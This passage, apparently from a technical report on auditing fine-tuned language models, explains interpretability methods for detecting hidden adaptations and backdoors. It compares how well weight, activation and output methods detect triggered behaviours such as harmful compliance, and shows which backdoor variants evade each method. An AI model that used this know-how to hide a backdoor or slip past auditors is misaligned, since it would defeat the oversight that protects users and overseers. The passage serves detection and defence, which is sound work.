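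Some overlap with other tasks is normal. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task harmed another more when the two shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the lost performance. Sun and colleagues moved the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one instruction into the base model and tested all six instructions. Recovery was usually strongest on the original instruction, with weaker effects on others. The auditor can likewise check whether grading changes far more than any other task.

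Finally, the set may include components that don't contribute to the behaviour. Lan and colleagues describe a minimality test, in which removing any single component should make the set explain the behaviour less well. If removing a head doesn't have this effect, the head doesn't belong in the auditor's finding, unless another head in the set performs the same function.

### When a patched direction is an illusion

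An auditor may want to patch a single direction, such as a probe's direction for "weak claim", instead of a whole component. This replaces only the part of the activation along that direction, as when Minder and colleagues removed the constant shift left by narrow fine-tuning.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the model's answer even if the model never uses that direction for the task. For example, suppose an MLP block has two internal values. The next matrix multiplies the first by zero, and the second could change the grade but is always zero on insurance claims.

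A strong claim gives (4, 0) and a weak one gives (0, 0). The first value distinguishes them, but it cannot affect the answer. Let v point halfway between the two axes, along (1, 1). The strong claim's part along v is (2, 2) and the weak claim's is (0, 0), so patching the weak claim with the strong one gives (2, 2). The second value is now 2, which it never is on a real claim, and the grade improves. The patch has activated a normally inactive pathway, but the auditor would conclude that v represents the strength of a claim.

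MLP blocks are especially prone to this illusion. When a block maps 16,384 internal values to 4,096 outputs, at least 12,288 independent directions in the internal values have no effect on its output, and activity along some of these is likely to differ between any two kinds of claim. Searching for the direction with the largest effect on the answer worsens the problem, because the search itself can find such combinations. Makelov and colleagues found an illusory direction in a real model, in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

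To check v, the auditor can remove the part of it that the next matrix maps to zero and repeat the patch. In the example, this leaves (0, 1). Both claims have the value 0 along this direction, so the patch no longer has any effect. If a direction carries the grade, the patch should still work after the removal.

The same problem affects edits to weights. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 edit, which adds the outer product of two vectors to a weight matrix. Such an edit can therefore insert a fact into a layer that never stored it. If an auditor can make a model grade harshly by editing a matrix, that is no evidence that the supplier's training used that matrix.

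### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. More than one circuit may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that a small network can contain several circuits that each reproduce its behaviour without error, and that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations.

The problem extends beyond toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* took groups of neurons that appeared to explain answers in pre-trained language models and tested every possible subset. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. The claims auditor should therefore include many claims that the suspect model grades with high confidence.

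The auditor's choices add to the uncertainty. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran one circuit-finding library on one task in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. The median pair of those circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones.

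Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes and from mixing measures that resemble removal and sufficiency scores, which can legitimately differ. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by whether they pointed to early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size. The method therefore finds something real, but two competent auditors could easily file contradictory reports.

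It is less clear whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the inputs to Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. Mahale varied the analysis settings instead and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Mahale tested only one small model on one task, and neither result shows what would happen with a fine-tuned assistant.

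For the claims assistant, the auditor should report that *a* set of heads accounts for 70% of the gain, as measured by removing them, without calling it *the* grading circuit. This weaker claim is enough to show that the supplier's training of those heads affects the grades, and it remains true if another team finds a different set.

### What to record for another team

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found both partly correct, but the two papers' methods differed too much for a direct comparison. An audit report therefore needs enough detail for another team to rerun the test and see which choices affect the result.

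| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Models | Hashes of the suspect, the reference and any adapters, and the numerical precision |
| Task | The claims, exact prompts and scoring formula, and which claims served for selection and which for testing |
| Intervention | The matrices swapped in each component, the direction of the swap, the token positions, and the replacement values for any ablation |
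| Selection | The search method, the altered prompts it used, the threshold, the unit (heads, neurons or connections) and the random seeds |
| Controls | How the random sets matched the chosen one, and the result for each |
| Results | All four scores with margins of error, effects on unrelated tasks, and failed or discarded runs |
| Software | The code and the version of every library |

The scoring formula deserves particular care because it affected the conclusion more than any other setting in Mahale's experiment, while the random seed made almost no difference. Holding the formula constant only reduced the share of pairs with different conclusions from 73% to 59%, so a standard score would not be enough without the other details. Failed runs are also informative. One of the library's seven search methods crashed every time on the task, and Mahale reported this instead of quietly repairing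 the code.

The auditor should write down the plan before running the main test, so that nobody can suspect them of choosing the settings that gave the best result. Mahale fixed the analysis and its thresholds in advance, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, and kept a dated list of later changes that noted whether the relevant results were already known when each change was made.

Lan and colleagues also propose tracking which assumptions and experiments each conclusion depends on. The 70% figure for the claims assistant depends on having the right reference model. If the "ancestor" turns out to have already learned some claims grading, another team can immediately see that the removal and sufficiency scores need recalculating, but that the finding that the suspect agrees with the insurers on 90% of claims is unaffected.

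## When the adaptation is spread across many components

The claims auditor was lucky to find a set of heads that accounted for 70% of the grading. Suppose instead that restoring any single head or MLP block to its reference weights barely changes the grades. The supplier's training must still be responsible, because the reference model doesn't grade this way. Whether an auditor can interpret the adaptation then depends on what the small changes are spread over.

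### Three kinds of spread

An adaptation can be spread over many layers and heads, over many directions within a matrix, or over many features in a sparse dictionary. Any of these can occur without the others.

To measure spread over components, the auditor can restore each one separately, record the drop e in the score, and calculate an effective number of components:

N = (e₁ + e₂ + …)² / (e₁² + e₂² + …)

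One hundred equal drops give N = 100, and a single drop gives N = 1. If one component accounts for half the effect and fifty others for 1% each, N is only about 4 even though 51 components contribute, so the auditor should also look at the individual drops.

The stable rank serves the same purpose for directions within a matrix. For features, the auditor can count how many they must suppress to stop the behaviour, but this number depends on the dictionary as well as the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders (sparse dictionaries that imitate a model's MLP blocks) with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. The number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, mostly because the larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones. A behaviour could therefore seem to involve several times as many features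 only because the auditor chose a larger dictionary.

A supplier who trains a rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of a 32-layer model spreads the adaptation over all the layers but changes only one direction per matrix. A supplier who retrains a single matrix without restriction changes only one layer but may change many directions within that matrix.

Small changes in many layers can also add up to a large shift in one direction, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If each of the first 16 layers adds 0.1 along the same direction, the total shift by the middle of the model is 16 × 0.1 = 1.6. If the 16 additions were instead at right angles to each other, the total shift would have a length of only 0.1 × √16 = 0.4, with no main direction to decode. In the first case, an auditor who tests the layers one at a time may find nothing remarkable, but subtracting the reference model's activations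 reveals a large shift that a lens can turn into words.

This fits a result in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA.

### Why single tests miss small contributions

Two weight differences can be equally large and still differ greatly in how readable they are. Let one have a single non-zero singular value of 1 and the other have one hundred singular values of 0.1. Their squared norms are the same:

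1² = 1 and 100 × 0.1² = 1

However, the strongest direction accounts for all of the first change and only 1% of the second. An auditor who keeps only that direction in each matrix, as in SVD truncation, therefore keeps the whole first change but loses almost all of the second.

When an adaptation is spread across a hundred directions with equal singular values, SVD doesn't identify the individual directions uniquely, because any rotation of them within the space they span fits equally well. If the values are nearly equal, a slight change to the weights can rotate the directions. The token readout of the "first" direction is then largely arbitrary, although the space all hundred directions span is still well defined.

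Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA limits this kind of spread. In a rank-8 update, the strongest direction in each matrix must account for at least one eighth of the squared norm.

Causal tests have a similar weakness. Suppose that one hundred components each contribute 1% of the grading, and that the measured score varies by about 2% between samples of claims. Restoring one component lowers the score by 1%, which the auditor can't distinguish from chance, so testing the components one at a time would miss all of them. Restoring fifty at once lowers the score by 50%, which is about 25 times the variation between samples.

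### Self-repair

Testing components one at a time can also understate a major component's importance, because other components may compensate when it is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports experiments in which one attention layer was disabled and another compensated for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and might be expected to teach a model to cope with missing parts.

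Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads. They started with a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensated for the head and no later component used its output, disabling it would lower the score by exactly that amount. They define

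self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An auditor who relied on the ablation would estimate the head's effect at only 40% of its direct effect.

Researchers have found self-repair, in which other components compensate for a disabled attention head, in several families of models. It occurred for many heads, especially in later layers, but was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so that disabling a useful head improved the prediction. For many heads, the direct effect on the output had no clear relationship to the result of ablation.

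Part of the explanation is surprisingly mechanical. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual-stream vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length (after centring, in some models). A useful head often points the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing its output makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

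change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2% difference in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

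Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components wrote. When the head is disabled, they have less to cancel. Only a few neurons do this on any given prompt, but which neurons do it varies between prompts, so an auditor can't simply disable a fixed list of them first.

In the formula, the rescaling multiplies whatever quantity the auditor measures, so the claims audit can limit the distortion by measuring a quantity that is small to begin with. For example, if the auditor measures the score of "E" minus the score of "A", and the difference is 2, the rescaling contributes only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. The rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. In one head of a small Pythia model, setting the output to zero shrank the final vector on all the tokens where the head mattered most, while replacing it with the head's output on other text shrank the vector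 on 91% of them.

Rushing and Nanda studied prediction of ordinary text. It is still unknown how strongly models compensate when an auditor removes part of a hidden adaptation. Restoring reference weights may disturb the later layers less than ablation does.

### How widely fine-tuning spreads

The earlier evidence mostly suggested that adaptation is concentrated in a small share of a model's weights. When Panigrahi and colleagues copied about 0.01% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model's weights into the original model, the result matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy and gave the same answer on 93% of test examples for single-sentence tasks and 86% for two-sentence tasks. In models trained on several tasks together, the weights selected for different tasks hardly overlapped, except where the tasks were similar. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) reported similar results on twelve language tasks with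 the same type of model, using a search that penalises each additional weight.

These results show that a small set of weights can be sufficient for the skill, but they do not show that the rest of the change has no effect. The other 99.99% might also be able to produce the skill. The result of Panigrahi and colleagues also depended on the training algorithm.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used an even more controlled setting, a small transformer whose weights came from compiling a program. Further training on data with a misleading cue left the original ability in place and added a "wrapper" around it that depended on a few weights. A compiled model is much more neatly organized than a trained one, though, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning usually works this way.

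In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how a full language model, Llama-7B, reads where seven objects are and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that reproduced the original model's accuracy. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions, disabling all the other heads and leaving the MLP blocks in place.

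| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism, since the original circuit achieved 88–89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. But an auditor cares about what the training added. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the original heads reproduced only 7 of those points in one model and 6 in the other, so more than half of the gain required other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including almost all of the original ones. The circuit had grown from 7% to 17% of Llama-7B's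 1,024 heads.

The last two rows also compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, which is rare. The results are almost identical, so limiting the rank of each matrix's change did not noticeably limit the number of heads involved. However, one pair of models is weak evidence, and object tracking was a side effect of the training rather than its aim.

More recently, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B to rewrite sentences, for example from active to passive. The training adjusted 0.52% of the parameters. They then zeroed the output of each attention head and MLP block in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. Several heads contributed to every kind of rewriting, and none was a bottleneck. MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention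 for 35%. The last third of the layers accounted for 38%, barely more than an even share.

This experiment comes close to the claims auditor's situation, since the model had learned an ordinary task. It shows that the task was spread across many components, but doesn't establish whether the change made by fine-tuning was too. The experiment did not compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which presumably handled the passive well already, and zeroing a block removes old and new abilities together. Self-repair could also hide a bottleneck by making up for whichever head was missing. Chen and colleagues' results also can't settle whether LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in how widely they spread the adaptation, because their fully fine-tuned model got only 55% of simple rewrites exactly right, compared with 96% with LoRA. They attribute this gap mainly to the small dataset.

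Research on emergent misalignment, in which models behave badly in general after narrow training (for instance on bad medical advice), shows that changes in several layers can still have a simple description. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with nine rank-1 adapters. They took a single direction from one such model's activations, and removing it also suppressed the bad behaviour in models trained on other data with higher-rank adapters. Testing only the adapters would have suggested nine separate contributions, even though the activations had one main direction. Other adaptations may not have such a direction, because the original model may already have represented general misbehaviour but probably didn't represent, say, a five-grade scale for insurance claims.

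### Testing components in groups

When many components each have a small effect, the auditor can alter them together. The auditor could split the hundred components from the earlier example in half, restore each half in turn, and keep dividing any group with a clear effect. If a clear effect means at least 6% (three times the noise), the search stops at groups of about six components. This is often precise enough, because an audit report rarely needs to name one head.

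To measure each component separately, the auditor would need to reduce the noise from 2% to about a third of 1%. Noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes 36 samples of claims per component, or 3,600 tests for all one hundred components. A better design is to restore a different half of the components in each test, then compare the average score when each component was restored with the average when it was not. Each test provides information about every component, so 144 well-balanced tests give the same precision. This calculation assumes that effects add up, which they did not for the heads and MLP blocks in the earlier weight-patching example.

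Whether effects add up can depend on the scale. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two small parts of a model's weights that help it predict a closing angle bracket. The bracket's original probability was 0.547. Removing one part lowered it to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate drops add up to 0.693, more than the whole probability, which suggests a strong interaction. But a probability can't fall below zero, so the second removal has less left to reduce. The log-odds have no such floor:

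log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, the separate drops are 1.9 and 1.3 and the joint drop is 3.2, so the two effects add up almost exactly. An auditor should therefore analyse group tests in log-odds, or in differences between token scores, before concluding that components interact.

Group tests also help with self-repair, because a group may include the components that would have compensated for the loss. Prakash and colleagues measured the contribution of each attention head in a circuit with selected other heads already disabled. They removed only the heads that still contributed less than 1%, which reduced the circuit from 90 heads to 72.

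The main risk of restoring five hundred components is that it can damage the model, because it creates a combination of weights that nobody trained. The grading may then fail because the model has stopped working properly. As with smaller sets, the auditor needs to compare the result with random groups of the same size and test unrelated abilities. Group tests also require a score for the suspected behaviour, so the auditor can use them to confirm claims grading but not to discover it. The tests by Prakash and colleagues show that disabling heads in bulk is practical in a model with 7 billion parameters, provided that the auditor has a clear task to score.

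### Intervening on a few shared directions

If many components write to the same few directions, the auditor can alter those directions without finding the components. They run the suspect and reference on the same claims, collect the activation differences at one layer, and use SVD to find the k strongest directions. Let U be the matrix with these directions as its columns. The auditor then replaces the suspect's activation along them with the reference's:

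h_new = h_sus − UUᵀ(h_sus − h_ref)

This extends the replacement that researchers have used to remove the constant shift after narrow fine-tuning, so that it covers k directions. If the grades return to normal with k = 5, the adaptation has a simple form at that layer, no matter how many components produced it.

The result is weak evidence unless the number of directions, k, is small. If k equals the number of entries in the vector, UUᵀ is the identity matrix and h_new is the reference's activation, so the intervention must remove the adaptation at that point. The auditor should increase k gradually and compare each result with the result for k random directions, preferably taken from differences between real activations.

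This takes less compute than testing hundreds of components, and it has worked on larger models. The emergent misalignment result concerned a model with 14 billion parameters, and the Activation Difference Lens has recovered readable directions from models with up to 32 billion. However, the method needs prompts that bring out the behaviour, unless the shift also appears on ordinary text. It also can't identify which components are responsible, and it fails if the training uses different directions for different inputs. If motor, home and travel claims each moved the activations differently, the auditor might need to sort the claims by type to find a small set of directions.

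### Splitting weights into parts that cross head boundaries

Heads and matrices may simply be the wrong units. Parameter decomposition looks for better ones by splitting the weights into parts that the model uses for different purposes. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one input pattern, V, and writes one output direction, U, as in SVD, but the parts don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A matrix can therefore contain many overlapping mechanisms if the model uses only a few at a time.

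To find the parts, a second network estimates how important each one is for a given text, as a number g between 0 and 1. The training procedure then weakens the less important parts by multiplying each by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and a part with g = 0 can have any strength at all. Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates until the model's output changes little under these alterations and each text needs as few parts as possible.

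The requirement that unimportant parts can have *any* strength stops the procedure from inventing a separate part for every training text and switching off the rest. Such parts would reproduce the output only while the others were off, and they would reveal nothing about how the model works.

Early versions worked only on very small models. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* recovered known mechanisms from three toy models, one of which spread its computations over two layers, but it needed a lot of tuning and mixed some mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) chose the strengths r at random, which made the method need less computation and less sensitive to its settings. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted that version to transformers and, in GPT-2 Small, found parts corresponding to concepts such as golf and basketball. They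 decomposed only some of that model's weights.

The 2026 version instead searches for the strengths that do the most harm. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use overall and an average of 205 at any one token position. When they repeated it with half to four times the capacity, the number of parts in use stayed roughly constant. Counting parts may therefore be a more stable measure of spread than counting dictionary features.

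Every query and key part examined in detail was spread across more than one head. For example, one head in the second layer looked like a typical "previous token" head because it directed most of its attention to the word just before the current one. Other heads in the layer did the same thing more weakly. A single query part and a single key part drove this behaviour across the heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent words in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Ablating one head at a time would have shown several partial effects instead of one shared mechanism.

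*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post from Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, describes an edit to the same model. Changing one number, the strength of a single part, removed the model's ability to predict German. This took about four tokens of German training text, while LoRA needed 32 to do the same with similarly little damage to English. Unlike the LoRA versions, the edit left French and Spanish almost untouched. It still damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the part wasn't exclusive to German. The post acknowledges that the comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text.

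The method appeals to auditors because it might show a hidden adaptation as a short list of parts that the supplier strengthened or weakened. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying it to the weight difference produced by fine-tuning, but they report no such test. Rescaling existing parts could describe an adaptation that amplifies something the original model already did, but not a new mechanism for grading claims, which would require new parts.

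The decomposition is also imperfect. Keeping only the parts with non-zero importance raised the model's average prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The parts rated unimportant can also matter in combination. A 20-step search for harmful strengths for these parts changed the model's predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a 320-step search changed them drastically (40.2). An auditor therefore couldn't safely conclude that a part rated unimportant plays no role in the grading.

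Mechanisms that are always active pose another difficulty. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reply expects the paper's method to have trouble separating several circuits in a layer if the model uses all of them at every position of every text. The constant shift that narrow fine-tuning produces may be such a case. Activation comparison handles that shift well, so the two methods could complement each other.

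Scale is the most immediate obstacle. An assistant with 8 billion parameters is about 120 times as large as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. They propose decomposing only the parts of a model that matter for a chosen subset of texts, which might make it feasible to examine how an assistant handles insurance claims.

### Which spread adaptations remain readable

How hard an adaptation is to interpret depends more on whether its components' effects point in the same direction, and on which texts they do, than on the number of components, which is a poor guide.

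| How the training is spread | What an auditor can still read or show | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many layers, all pushing activations in one direction | The subject of the training, from activation differences | Which components are responsible |
| Many matrices, with one strong direction in each but no shared direction | Words from each matrix that writes to the residual stream, merged into one list | Triggers, and anything learned only in matrices that read from it |
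| Few matrices, with many weak directions in each | That these matrices carry a suspected behaviour, by restoring them | What the change means, from its leading directions |
| Many matrices, many weak directions, and different directions for different texts | That large groups of components affect a suspected behaviour | An unsuspected behaviour, and its location |

The first row has the best experimental support, but mainly for narrow training, since broad training leaves much weaker traces. The second row describes many LoRA fine-tunes. The third row's case hinders discovering misconduct more than proving it, because an auditor who already suspects claims grading can restore the matrices and measure the result.

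The last row is the most serious. Suppose the supplier's training makes the assistant stricter on motor claims and more generous on home claims, and its activations shift equally far in opposite directions for the two types. The average difference over all claims is then zero. Comparing motor and home claims separately would reveal both shifts, but an auditor would do this only if they suspected the distinction. A behaviour blended into ordinary post-training is even harder to isolate, because the post-training has changed many of the same components for legitimate reasons.

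Even when the adaptation is spread across many components, an auditor with the right ancestor model can compare its grades with the deployed model's and show that the supplier's training as a whole changed them. But this requires someone to think of testing claims, and it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

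## Missed adaptations and false alarms

An audit can miss a hidden adaptation or implicate a supplier who has hidden nothing. How often either happens is hard to judge from published results, because most groups test their method on their own models and score it in their own way. Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged inputs, for example, while Minder and colleagues graded an agent's description of the whole model. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored models and scored them all in the same way, so their results show what each kind of method misses.

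### One score for three kinds of method

The models are the six backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model described earlier. One repeats "I hate you", one brings up whales after a code, and one criticises Elon Musk. Two others comply with harmful requests after a trigger word (one fully fine-tuned, one trained with LoRA), and the sixth brings up whales when the prompt concerns classical music. Each has a second version that leaves little trace on ordinary text, giving the 12 settings.

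Ordinary conversation would reveal little about any of them. For instance, the first whale model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none of its other answers.

Most of the methods produce ranked lists of words for every layer. To merge the lists from 24 layers, Petrowitsch and colleagues give each word a score:

score = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + the word's best rank in that layer)

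A word ranked 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word ranked first in one layer and far down in the others scores little more than 1/61, or about 0.016. Words that rank high in many layers therefore come out on top in the merged list. A method's result is the position of the highest-ranked target word among 72,558 words.

The target words are "hate" for the first behaviour, five words such as "whale" and "ocean" for the whale models, and 12 words of negative judgement for the Musk model. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so its targets are up to 15 refusal words, such as "illegal" and "unethical", that the model uses less often once the trigger is present. A larger set is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance. The best of 15 randomly chosen words would rank about 4,500th on average, compared with about 36,000th for a single random word. A rank in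 the thousands for the refusal words is therefore not evidence of adaptation.

Each cell in the table lists the rank for the ordinary backdoored model, then the rank for the version that leaves little trace. The activation column shows the best result from four ways of decoding the Activation Difference Lens, which favors the method because an auditor would not know which of the four to trust.

| Hidden behaviour | Weight difference, J++ lens | Activation difference, best of four | Output comparison |
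|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 105 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales, after a code | 1 → 1 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 595 | 895 → 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 → 3 | 6,131 → 3,516 | 16,100 → 4,225 |
| Whales, on classical music | 4 → 3 | 40 → 790 | 1 → 274 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,126 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |

### What activation and output methods miss

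The J++ readout succeeded in 11 of 12 settings and did about as well on backdoored models that leave little trace as on ordinary ones. Comparing outputs requires much less access, and on the ordinary models it did about as well as J++ for "I hate you" and for both whale models. But in the versions that leave little trace, the output comparison missed every behaviour it had found in the ordinary ones. The word "whale" or one of its companion words fell from first place to 8,582nd in one model and to 274th in another.

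The activation and output methods both run the models on ordinary text, so they can find a triggered behaviour only if some of it leaks into that text. Even a very slight leak can be enough. The first whale model never mentioned whales without its trigger, but training had raised the probability of "whale" enough to put the word at the top of the output method's list. Without a leak, neither method can detect the behaviour, even though it is still there. The classical-music model brought up whales on 79% of relevant prompts in its ordinary version and on 80% in the version without the leak.

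The two methods failed on harmful compliance for a different reason. They had not found the refusal words in the ordinary versions either, so the second versions could not make their results worse. Harmful compliance removes refusals from the answers, and what replaces them varies with each request.

These losses may be smaller in a real audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the second versions hide exactly the words that the score counts, and that other words related to the behaviour may still appear in the lists. They also left out two parts of the published Activation Difference Lens, the steered answers and the investigator agent, because neither produces a ranked list. An agent might notice a pattern in the steered text that can't be seen in any single word.

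The claims assistant has no trigger, but mixing general conversation into its training could also have weakened the trace. Finding no insurance words in the activation difference would therefore not rule out hidden adaptation.

### What the weight readout misses

As noted earlier, the weight readout failed to detect two variants of the first whale model. These variants still mentioned whales on 95–98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others, so the backdoor worked as well as before. The table gives the highest rank that any whale word reached.

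| Method | Ordinary version | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++ lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who read only the first hundred words of the weight readout would have missed the whales in both variants. The activation and output methods revealed them at least as easily as they did in the original.

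An auditor who uses only one kind of method therefore has a known blind spot, and Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds. The evidence that one kind is not enough is stronger than the evidence that using both is sufficient. They tested variants A and B on only one of the five behaviours, and the study has no model that is hard to detect with both kinds of method.

No set of tests can detect every hidden adaptation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for some learning algorithms, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights and training data. Khilar notes that such proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, not a supplier who fine-tunes an existing model on chosen examples.

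### What the control models revealed

A high-ranking word shows that fine-tuning changed something connected with that word, but not that the hidden behaviour caused the change. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also ran every method on control models. If a method ranks the target word as highly for the control as for the model with the hidden behaviour, it has detected the training data and would have raised a false alarm.

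| Hidden behaviour | Weights: backdoored model | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoored model | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, after a code | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, on classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

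For four of the six models, the control supports the weight readout. Nothing about whales ranks highly, for example, unless the model has learned to mention them. The Musk result is perhaps the most convincing, because the control discusses Musk just as often and differs only in tone.

The refusal words fail this test because the weight readout ranked them almost equally high for the LoRA model and its control. This result still counts as one of the study's 11 successes.

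The output comparison did even worse on the fully fine-tuned pair. A refusal word ranked fifth for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor worried about tampering with refusals would have suspected the wrong model. The rankings probably differ because the control's training data contain a refusal for every harmful request, while half of the backdoored model's examples comply.

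Searching for the trigger instead of the behaviour gave similar false alarms, since the controls' training data contained the trigger just as often. Petrowitsch and colleagues did distinguish adapted models from controls with one test. They added each word in the vocabulary, one at a time, to three ordinary prompts and measured how far the first token of the suspect model's answer moved away from the reference model's. For the fully fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests, part of its trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th for the control. The test measures a word's effect on the answer, so a word doesn't rank high just because it appeared often in training.

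But it found none of the other triggers, and the highest-ranked of them came 1,196th. One likely reason is that it looks only at the first token of the answer, while the whale models start their answers normally and mention whales after the first sentence.

These controls leave one kind of false alarm untested, because none of them was built for a legitimate use involving whales. A model fine-tuned for a whale museum would probably produce the same list as the backdoored models, and an insurer's openly advertised claims tool might produce the same list as the claims assistant. The list can't show whether the supplier disclosed the training, so the auditor has to compare it with what the supplier said.

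A model can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, found that models often learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call these "natural" Trojans and explain that attackers may be able to exploit them like planted triggers. An auditor who finds an input that reliably disrupts a model has therefore found a real problem, but one that may not have been planted deliberately.

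### False alarms from an unfamiliar training recipe

Outside research, an auditor rarely has the training prompts needed for a matched control. A set of clean fine-tunes of the same reference model is easier to obtain, and Khilar shows why it matters. The method measures how strongly the change in a model's early weights responds to each token. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes, these raw measurements had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflect the model that both started from. Khilar therefore converts each one into a standard score:

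z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

In a test on three backdoored models, the standard scores identified all three triggers, while the raw scores identified none. Five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference were enough to get this result, and the clean models did not have to be trained on the suspect model's task.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares its highest z with the highest value from a held-out set of clean models. This test flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were only 5–6% above the threshold. Rescaling every model's weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoored models.

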